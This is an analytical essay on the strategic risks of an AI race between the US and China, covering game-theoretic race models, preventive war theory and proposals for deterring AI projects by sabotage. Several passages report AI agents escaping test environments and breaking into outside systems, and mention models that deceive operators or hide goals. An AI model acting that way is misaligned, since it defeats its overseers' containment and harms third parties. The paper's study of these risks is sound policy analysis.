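People who exaggerate a rival's progress can reduce safety even if they say nothing about the rival's intentions. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, with enmity at 0.4. It will choose a safety level of 0.25, which makes the chance of disaster 75% when it could have been 50%. Misjudging the gap is easy because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and the available tests of it are imprecise.

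In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state will deploy a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. They do not find that this restraint holds in general among highly hostile rivals. Hostility therefore matters in their model, as it does in Armstrong's, although the two models set up the problem differently.

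### Whether growing danger would stop a race

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that developers would slow down once the danger became obvious. In its basic model, a firm that stops advancing is no longer at risk, and a more dangerous technology always shortens the race. The result changes if the firm's existing systems keep running after it stops advancing, so that the risk continues. In that case, only the speed at which the risk is growing restrains the firm. A severe but constant risk cannot stop the race, because the firm faces it whether or not it keeps racing.

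A firm has less reason to avoid extra risk of catastrophe when the risk is already high, because it has less future income to lose. Suppose a firm earns 1 unit a year until a catastrophe occurs, and discounts future earnings at 5% a year. With no risk of catastrophe, those earnings are worth 1/0.05 = 20 units today. A 1% annual risk reduces this to 1/0.06, or about 16.7 units, a loss of about 3.3. If the annual risk is already 15%, the earnings are worth only 5 units, and another percentage point reduces them to about 4.8, a loss of about 0.2.

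People who favour racing often say that a rival will build dangerous AI anyway. Someone who believes this already expects a high risk of catastrophe and may see little harm in adding to it. Warning such a person about AI's dangers could even be counterproductive, unless the warning also showed that slowing down would reduce them.

### Racing when a rival might race

In the models so far, the race is mostly a given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether a country should enter it. The table's first three rows show their prisoner's dilemma and the two revisions discussed earlier, and the fourth shows their final revision.

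| Step | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. A race is very dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. First place may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the scores in each row matters. In the first row, both countries race and get 2, when they could have had 3.

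The trap is worse in the second row, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if it races. Critics of racing spend much of their effort warning how dangerous a race would be. They may be right, but the danger doesn't change what a self-interested government should do as long as it would rather join a dangerous race than let the rival race alone.

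In the third row, racing is still weakly dominant: it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If the rival races with probability q, racing has an expected score of 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, while holding back has an expected score of 3 − 3q. The difference is q, so racing is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the rival will race. A government that put the chance at 10% would expect 2.8 from racing and 2.7 from holding back.

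The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth row. Raising the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, restraint is better if q is below two thirds. If mutual restraint scored 3.5, the order of the scores would be the same, but q would have to be below one third. So the argument has to show that mutual restraint is better by a large enough margin to justify the risk of trusting the rival.

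Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the 5 by citing the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. But two countries that are merely not racing don't get all those benefits, since they may have no inspections, no joint safety research, and no credible way to punish cheating. So the fourth row describes a world where at least some of these arrangements already exist.

They also argue that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself. This could make restraint the better choice even with the scores in the third row. Suppose the rival would race with probability 90% if the country raced. Racing then scores 3 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.2. Restraint scores higher only if it brings the rival's probability of racing below 60%. In general, restraint has to cut the rival's chance of racing by more than a third.

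That is a lot to ask, though perhaps not too much if China is not racing yet, because American conduct might still affect whether it starts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country that holds back can also use threats and offers to stop a rival from racing. But China's leaders would have to notice the restraint and believe it, and they would have little reason to believe it if the US government announced a slower pace while American companies carried on as before.

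Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a more radical way to change the game in a footnote, then set it aside. All four rows assume that the worst outcome for a country is that only its rival races, but extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If two racers threaten everyone's survival enough, the score for both racing should fall below 0, and a country should hold back even when it is sure that its rival will race. Armstrong's model gives this some support. When a team drops out, the leader has nobody close behind and can be safer. A country that is behind and thinks a disaster would be much worse than losing should therefore want to drop out, provided that the leader then takes more care.

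### The RAND study

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, derives its payoffs from a few separate quantities, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk.

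Accelerating alone raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than that, it is a coordination game, much like the stag hunt in the fourth row above.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 60 = 18. If c is 10, a country whose rival holds back gets 78 by accelerating and 70 by holding back, so it accelerates. If c is 30, it gets 58 by accelerating, which is less than the 70 from holding back, so mutual restraint is stable. This differs from the second row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, where more danger did not change the best choice. In the RAND model, the danger also harms a country that races alone, so enough danger can make racing alone unattractive.

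Fear of the rival affects B, the payoff for coming second. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive because the second country can still adopt and use AGI, so it loses some standing but is otherwise intact. If people came to believe that losing would destroy the nation, B would be far below zero. At B = −200, with everything else the same, the gain from accelerating would be 0.3 × 300 = 90, and only a catastrophic risk worth more than 90 could make mutual restraint stable.

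Even in the coordination game, a country does better to accelerate if it expects its rival to. In the example, accelerating is better by 18 whatever the value of c. This result depends on the assumption that the catastrophic risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so c cancels out. The study lists this assumption among its limitations, and it probably makes racing look better than it is. Suppose c is 30 if one country accelerates and 50 if both do. Against an accelerating rival, a country then gets 20 from accelerating and 22 from holding back. Accelerating in response to a rival is therefore better only if it adds little to the catastrophic risk.

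The study also considers a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and each country earns something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If countries fix their pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Here C is a country's payoff per round when both hold back, and F is its payoff per round when it accelerates alone. With the original figures and c at 10, the second bracket is 8. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, C must exceed F by about 0.9 for restraint to hold. If the chance is 50%, C must exceed F by 8, or nine times as much. An agreement is therefore much easier to sustain while AGI seems far off. A politician who convinces both sides that AGI is imminent makes restraint harder, whether or not the prediction is true.

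If countries can respond to each other's conduct, the threat to accelerate in return can also help keep both patient, but only if each can detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise verification. A newer RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Philip Root (2026), begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would give both the most economic growth.

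### Safety research needs the ability to stop

Much technical safety research only tells developers when they ought to stop, though many people who favour racing expect it to keep AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple picture by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far. The developer is safe while its range stays ahead of its frontier. Researchers can extend the range and measure how close the frontier is to passing it. If the frontier is about to pass it, the developer has to hold back until the range is extended.

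Accurate safety tests protect nobody if the developer can't hold back a model that fails them. Researchers might find that a new model could deceive its operators or help someone build a weapon, and auditors might find that it has hidden goals, but a developer who thinks a rival is two months behind may release it anyway. The same problem affects research on AI control, which aims to let people use a model safely even if it is working against them. Most researchers in that field admit that their methods work only up to a certain level of capability, so a developer who relies on them must be able to stop at that level.

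Some of this research is still useful to a company that is racing. A test may reveal a fault that engineers can fix in an afternoon, or it may persuade outsiders to step in. Some research extends the safety range directly. But harder faults are likely to take longer to fix, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to release a model without fixing them. Competition also encourages companies to assign their staff and AI systems to making models more capable.

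In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. People could still shut those agents down, but the incidents add evidence that developers can fail to contain the models they are testing.

Technical research also addresses only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller shocks that brings down society, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Alignment alone would remove only the first. If each had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 11.5%.

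The remaining dangers call for laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time however capable AI is. AI might help people negotiate or draft legislation, but a parliament still needs time to debate a bill, and people need time to get used to a new law. A race shortens that time and encourages developers to keep their work secret, so the public knows less about what it is supposed to regulate.

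### How urgency changes the risk people accept

In the Armstrong model, developers know that they are giving up safety. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China has lowered the threshold of acceptable risk for military AI, so that systems which would once have failed can now pass. Such a change in the standard would be harder to notice. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

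Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr did not oppose the arms race, and he believed President Truman was right to use the atomic bomb against Japan. Yet he helped found the formal study of technological risk, and he thought engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people per year.

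In the earlier example weighing domination against extinction, racing added seven percentage points to the risk of extinction, an invented figure. For each person, a 7% risk is 700 times Starr's annual limit, or 70 times that limit if the risk is spread over ten years. To stay within what Starr thought tolerable for a power station, racing would have to add less than a tenth of a percentage point over ten years.

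Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now both estimate the risk and judge whether it is low enough. They say the companies borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from older engineering fields but weaken their meanings. A military that accepts these weaker standards may deploy systems that fail in combat or that an enemy can hack. Hurrying to beat China would then make the United States easier for China to attack. They also cite Starr's view that autocracies and military organisations focus on the welfare of the regime and give less weight to harm to individuals. A democracy that adopted this attitude to defeat an autocracy would give up part of what it was defending.

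This argument has weaknesses. Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, and armies have always accepted greater risks in wartime than electricity companies do. An army facing an opponent with much better AI might save lives by using an imperfect system of its own. Khlaaf and Myers West also call existential risk from AI "speculative", so they would probably reject much of the case against racing set out above. Yet both they and people who fear superintelligence object that urgency gives officials a reason not to wait for the tests, whether the worry is that AI will be too powerful or that it won't work. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could weaken safety regulation, and quote the Trump administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

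### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue that a large lead gives a developer time to be careful, and the Armstrong model supports this. At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 60% with a lead of 0.4. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

But the way a country gains its lead may affect how frightened its rival is, and a growing lead makes people safer only if it grows proportionally faster than the fear it causes. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while the rival's enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. The country would have spent a great deal of money and political effort without reducing the risk.

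The leader must also be willing to use up its lead on safety. In the model, it puts all the lead it can spare into safety, because winning by a little is as good as winning by a lot. A real company may earn more by being further ahead. A government that seeks primacy has an even stronger reason not to slow down, since it wants to stay far enough ahead to dominate its rival. If it has a lead of 24 months and believes it needs 18 to dominate, it can spend only six on safety. A government that only wanted to avoid being dominated could spend more than the full 24. Promises to pause may not ensure that a leader slows down either, since they can be weakened, as Anthropic's was in 2026.

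*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) looked at how people behave when they are ahead. The researchers paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

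The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict unsafe choices either. The remaining results came from searching the data for other patterns, so they are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

The clearest pattern was imitation. If an opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a participant would make one rose by roughly 80 to 90%. People who were behind also tended to take more risks. Being ahead made people slightly more careful when both players had chosen safely in the previous round, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

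How the leader had been playing also seems to have mattered. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, a bigger lead no longer went with safer play and, if anything, went with slightly more risk. Winners had also made more unsafe choices on average than losers. An experimental game is very different from a government AI project, and the risk in this one fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere. Still, the result is a problem for any plan to cut corners now and be careful later, because participants who were ahead and had just made an unsafe choice showed no sign of playing more safely.

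## How a bid for primacy can lead to war

In most of the race models so far, a country that falls behind can only speed up or hold back. A real government could also attack its rival's AI project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want to race to superintelligence should expect such an attack. The case for racing assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. A government that understood this would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival, and would have to act before the rival finished, because afterwards it would be too weak.

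Katzke and Futerman work out what follows from these assumptions without defending them. Someone who doubts that first place would be decisive can therefore ignore their argument, but that doubt also removes the main reason to race.

### Three ways a race might avoid an attack

According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three cases: if China did not realise what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself.

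They think the case for racing would be contradictory if China were unaware of what superintelligence could do, because that case assumes China is racing too. American leaders might still race, though, because they expect China to become aware later, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024. Until then, the United States would be fairly safe from attack. China's leaders may well be in roughly this position now, since they know about AGI but most of their influential advisers doubt that it is close. But American politicians who want public support for a race have to explain what superintelligence could do, which could also alert Chinese officials.

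Keeping the project secret would be even harder. Katzke and Futerman point out that China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The United States couldn't hide its data centres, but it might hide what the models inside them can do, at least for some months, if the data centres also served ordinary customers. This partial secrecy may be worse than none, because a government that can see a rival's enormous data centres but not their purpose has reason to assume the worst.

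China would have little reason to risk a war if it expected to win the AI race, but it would expect to win only if the race were close. In a close race, neither country would have time to spare for safety. An American government cannot rely on Chinese optimism to prevent a war and also build the lead of a year or two that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want. Chinese leaders might also lose their optimism very quickly, for example after an American company released a much better model.

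The list of exceptions omits the possibility that China would understand everything, know that it was losing, and still not attack, because it feared retaliation or doubted that an attack would work. Katzke and Futerman think a government might attack despite the risk of retaliation. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. That is weak evidence, because the players' decisions don't put lives at risk. Much of the disagreement about preventive attack is about whether it could stay limited.

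Katzke and Futerman also identify a problem with protecting an American project against spies. If China can steal the research, it keeps pace and the United States gains little from its spending. But preventing theft gives China more reason to attack. Moving all the work to one guarded site would make this worse, since a single strike could then destroy the project. Better security is probably still worth having despite this risk.

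They give an example of how a government might weigh the risks. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control of it or dominate everyone, and the United States considers either outcome as bad as losing control itself. Building is the smaller risk, so the United States builds it. But adding an invented 15% chance that building it provokes an equally bad war raises the risk of building to 23.5% (15% plus a tenth of the remaining 85%). This exceeds the 20% risk of holding back, which becomes the better choice.

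Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt described earlier. Each scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives 2 to the country that holds back and 0 to the one that races. This doesn't match their text, because it would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. With those two numbers swapped, the table fits their description, and restraint is better unless the rival is more than about 89% likely to race. That threshold is very high, but it depends on the score of 10, which they assume rather than derive.

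### Why a declining state may prefer to fight

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why they sometimes can't. First, each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to bluff. Second, the two sides may face a commitment problem, in which both would accept a deal if somebody could enforce it, but nobody can, and one of them will later have a reason to break it.

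Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. In his model, a rising state and a declining one divide something worth 1 unit in each period. The rising state would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period onward with a higher probability, p₂. Both states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, and a war costs the declining state c. The rising state cannot bind itself to go easy later, so once it is stronger it will demand as much as the other state would rather give up than fight over. The declining state prefers to fight now if

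δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that having everything for ever is worth 10 units. Let p₁ be 0.5, p₂ be 0.9 and c be 1. The left side is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining state fights. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning 10 units and loses 1 unit in the war, so its expected payoff is 4. If it waits, it can get at most 1 unit, by receiving everything in the first period, because the rising state will demand everything after that.

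According to Fearon, the declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. Chinese leaders could therefore believe the promise of non-aggression that Aschenbrenner proposes and still want to prevent American superintelligence, because they would have to accept whatever the United States asked for next.

The risk of war depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If the rising state's chance of winning went only from 50% to 55% in one period, the left side of the inequality would be 0.495 − 0.5, which is below zero, so the two states could agree on a peaceful division. A country that grows stronger slowly can compensate its rival along the way. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous partly because it could shift power too quickly for any single concession to compensate the rival.

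In this example, war costs barely affect the declining state's decision while c is below 1. The inequality multiplies them by only 0.01, because high costs also weaken the declining state's bargaining position later. Once c reaches 1, the rising state can already demand everything and the inequality no longer applies. Higher costs then do deter the declining state. It gets 5 − c from fighting and 1 from giving in, so it gives in if c is above 4. A nuclear war would surely cost more than that, so Fearon's argument supports preventive war between nuclear powers only if the attacker thinks it can avoid a nuclear exchange.

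Fearon's main historical case is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and were willing to run serious risks to stop it. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to break that promise, so it would not have been credible. Fearon thinks the fear of Russia's growth mainly made German leaders more willing to take risks, and he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

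*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has it, mostly because of the commitment problem. Fearon also suggests that a rising state can reduce its rival's reason to attack by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. A government seeking primacy has ruled this out, since it wants the largest possible lead over its rival.

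### From sabotage to strikes on data centres

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would probably try covert attacks before using missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly open attacks.

- Intelligence agencies spy on developers' phones, workplace messages and buildings.
- Bribed or blackmailed insiders tamper with training data or model weights, and hackers make chips fail more often, so that a new model turns out disappointing and nobody knows why.
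- Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants on which a data centre depends, or delete its code.
- Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or their power plants.
- The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a well-known precedent for covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because the milder steps would be enough.

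Let a be the chance that the rival will dominate if nobody stops it, b the chance that an attack stops it, and e the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If nuclear war is twice as bad as domination, attacking beats doing nothing when

a × b > 2 × e.

The table uses invented values for b and e.

| Step | Chance of stopping the project (b) | Chance of nuclear war (e) | Worth doing if the rival's chance of dominating (a) is above |
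|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 3% | 15% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 70% | 20% | 57% |

Each step is compared with doing nothing, which is the right comparison only once the milder steps have failed. A government that puts its rival's chance of dominating at 30% should sabotage and hack but not bomb. If it later puts the chance at 60%, and the rival has learned to keep hackers out, it should bomb. Good computer security in one state and fear of losing in the other therefore both make bombing more likely.

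Fear of losing comes partly from what people say. An American official who tells the public that the winner of the race will rule the world is also telling Chinese generals that a is high. Commenting on a RAND study of preventive attack in *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, answers the question of whether the AI race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". That leaves AI policy experts with an awkward choice between explaining to governments how much AI could change the world and saying little about it. Clark notes that most people would want to inform governments, but he doesn't think that settles the matter.

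### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default, because data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

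They reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence for the same reason. It would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to missiles, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. In their view, the project's supporters assume that China would accept permanent inferiority or a serious risk of extinction without trying to prevent it. They think such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

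To work as a deterrent, MAIM needs several things:

- Each state must be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, which may require inspections as well as spying.
- Each must be able to set the other's project back, preferably by cyberattack.
- Both must know in advance which actions will bring which response, so that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a war.
- Neither may make its data centres invulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.
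- Only states that behave rationally may have large numbers of AI chips.

They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people.

Critics have challenged several parts of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop an AI project. They note that Hendrycks and colleagues, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), disagree on this point. Abecassis described the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that governments would carry out the threat, citing Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's response to MAIM, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". They find it hard to imagine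 China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looked harmless.

That doubt seems right for missile strikes but less convincing for covert sabotage, where states already take risks. But sabotage that nobody notices can only delay a project, because deterrence requires the other side to know what happened and why. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives hackers good cover, but a victim that blames a software bug will simply try again.

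The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after warheads have exploded on its territory, when there is little doubt that it has been attacked. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before any harm has occurred, because it judges that a rival's research has gone too far. That judgement is difficult because AI improves gradually and the same chips can serve customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, a government that waited for clear evidence would probably act too late, and one that didn't wait would sometimes attack a harmless project.

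Hendrycks and colleagues give a fair answer to the worry that states will protect their data centres. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. But a government that believes its survival depends on AI may be willing to pay that much. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give states time and a reason to agree on inspections.

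*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "compelling" but objects to a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Resilience could also help with Fearon's problem. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that can do this lowers p₂, its rival's later chance of winning, and so has less reason to fight now.

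MAIM may be a flawed deterrent, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants primacy. The bid will probably fail if rivals can easily sabotage it, and if they can't, a frightened rival has to choose between attacking with missiles and submitting.

### Nuclear weapons, faster decisions and Taiwan

An AI race could lead to war through a preventive attack on an AI project. It could also make nuclear war more likely in a crisis unrelated to AI.

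Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to give priority to these weapons, because a country that can always retaliate has no need to fire first. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists also think stability requires each side to remain vulnerable to the other. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to coerce others.

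Even if AI never becomes able to find every submarine, people may fear that it will. Rendall and colleagues think unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack. Fearon's model shows one reason. Suppose two states each have a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 30% of what they are arguing about. Each would then prefer any share above 20% to fighting, so they can agree on any division that gives the first state between 20% and 80%. If whoever strikes first has a 70% chance of winning, each state needs at least 40% to have no reason to strike, and only divisions between 40% and 60% are safe. A nuclear war would do far more damage than this, so a safe agreement would nearly always exist, but the advantage of striking first would leave the two governments less room for mistakes while looking for it.

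American writers have given Chinese officials reasons for such fears. As Katzke and Futerman point out, Amodei hoped that military superiority for the democracies could lead to an "eternal 1991". For the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 was the year the Soviet Union, the other great communist state, collapsed.

Rendall and colleagues also worry about the speed of decisions. As militaries automate more of their work, leaders in a crisis have less time to think, and some governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several states have promised not to, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as "dead hand", and a state falling behind might find something similar attractive. AI might make calmer decisions than frightened people, but it might also miss things that people understand without being told, or an enemy might manipulate it. Rendall and colleagues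 cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks AI that assumed purely rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Secret cyberweapons make bluffing and misjudgement more likely. Fearon describes how Russia refused to compromise with Japan before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but could not prove this to Russia without spoiling the plan. A state that has hidden malicious code in its rival's command systems has the same problem, because revealing the code would give the rival a chance to remove it. Both sides might then enter a crisis expecting to win.

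Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a confrontation there more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan's chip plants are also among the few targets outside the United States whose destruction would slow American AI. But the chips already installed in American data centres would keep running, so an attack on Taiwan would do little to stop an American project that was a few months from success.

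The chip plants also make a compromise over Taiwan harder. Fearon points out that states have trouble bargaining over territory that is itself a source of power, since any concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. If AI chips determine which state is strongest, Taiwan becomes this kind of territory. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes share one basic mechanism, which would help explain why a race to superintelligence seems to produce all of them.

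### Why a preventive attack may be unlikely

The arguments so far show why a government might attack, but governments often have such reasons and don't act on them. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the political conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is "low in absolute terms". Hendrycks and colleagues, near the other extreme, expect states to sabotage any serious bid for dominance.

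Rendall and colleagues take seriously the reasons to doubt that a state would attack its rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and most leaders will probably dismiss it as science fiction until they see it. An attack might not destroy the programme. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, so the attacker would risk its own cities to prevent a danger that might never come.

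These are strong reasons, and they fit the calculations above. On the table's figures, a leader who sees a 5% chance that a rival will dominate would not approve even covert sabotage. But these reasons mostly support expecting peace while governments remain sceptical. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They compare this situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change in the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash may be right that the average risk is low, even if most of it falls within a few very dangerous months.

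A different reason for optimism is that a faster race might be safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) asks whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. In a chapter called "Racing toward clarity", the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable. If governments are most likely to miscalculate while nobody knows what AGI can do, there is a case for getting through that period quickly. Rendall and colleagues also cite several scholars, including Kreps, who think that AGI, once developed, could reduce misperception because it may be less prone than people to emotion and muddled thinking.

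Better information about relative strength would help with only one of Fearon's two causes of war. Two governments that know exactly how strong they both are cannot go to war because they overestimate themselves, but they can still face a commitment problem. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both sides agree about who is stronger and who soon will be, and they fight partly because they agree. A faster shift in power makes the problem worse, because the balance changes more in each period. It also leaves the rival less time to organise an attack, which is a real advantage, but a government can prepare sabotage years ahead.

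### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues are unusual in weighing all three dangers of a race together. The United States might lose, a war might break out, or humans might lose control of the AI. Racing is supposed to reduce the first danger, but only one country can win, and it might not be the United States. They see war as a new version of an old and serious problem. They think loss of control could be far worse than losing the race or fighting a war, because it could end in human extinction. They recommend that the United States prioritise AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking China into a race.

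They don't quantify any of this, and they say it is very hard to predict how AGI will affect relations between states. They therefore make a stronger case about which dangers would be most severe than about which carry the most expected harm. Someone who thought loss of control very unlikely could accept most of their article and still worry more about losing. They reply that so many leading experts have warned about extinction that even someone who thinks the warnings are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them. That justifies a good deal of caution, but whether it justifies more caution about AI than about China depends on how likely each danger is.

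Their most useful observation is that leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, but also unlikely to guard against losing control of it. If they are convinced that it is real, they may take more care with their own systems and become more afraid of everyone else's. A warning that focuses on China is likely to make them more afraid without making them more careful.

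Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several of these dangers not occurring. Rendall and colleagues note that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese preventive attack. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting an American safety regime, or disarm and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. Aschenbrenner treats a first strike mainly as a danger of a close race, but Fearon's argument implies that a rival has more reason to attack when it sees itself falling hopelessly behind.

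### Whether primacy would be stable

Even if the United States reached AGI first without being attacked, a preventive war could still follow. Burdette and Demelash find that such a war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one, which makes the country that already has AGI the more likely attacker.

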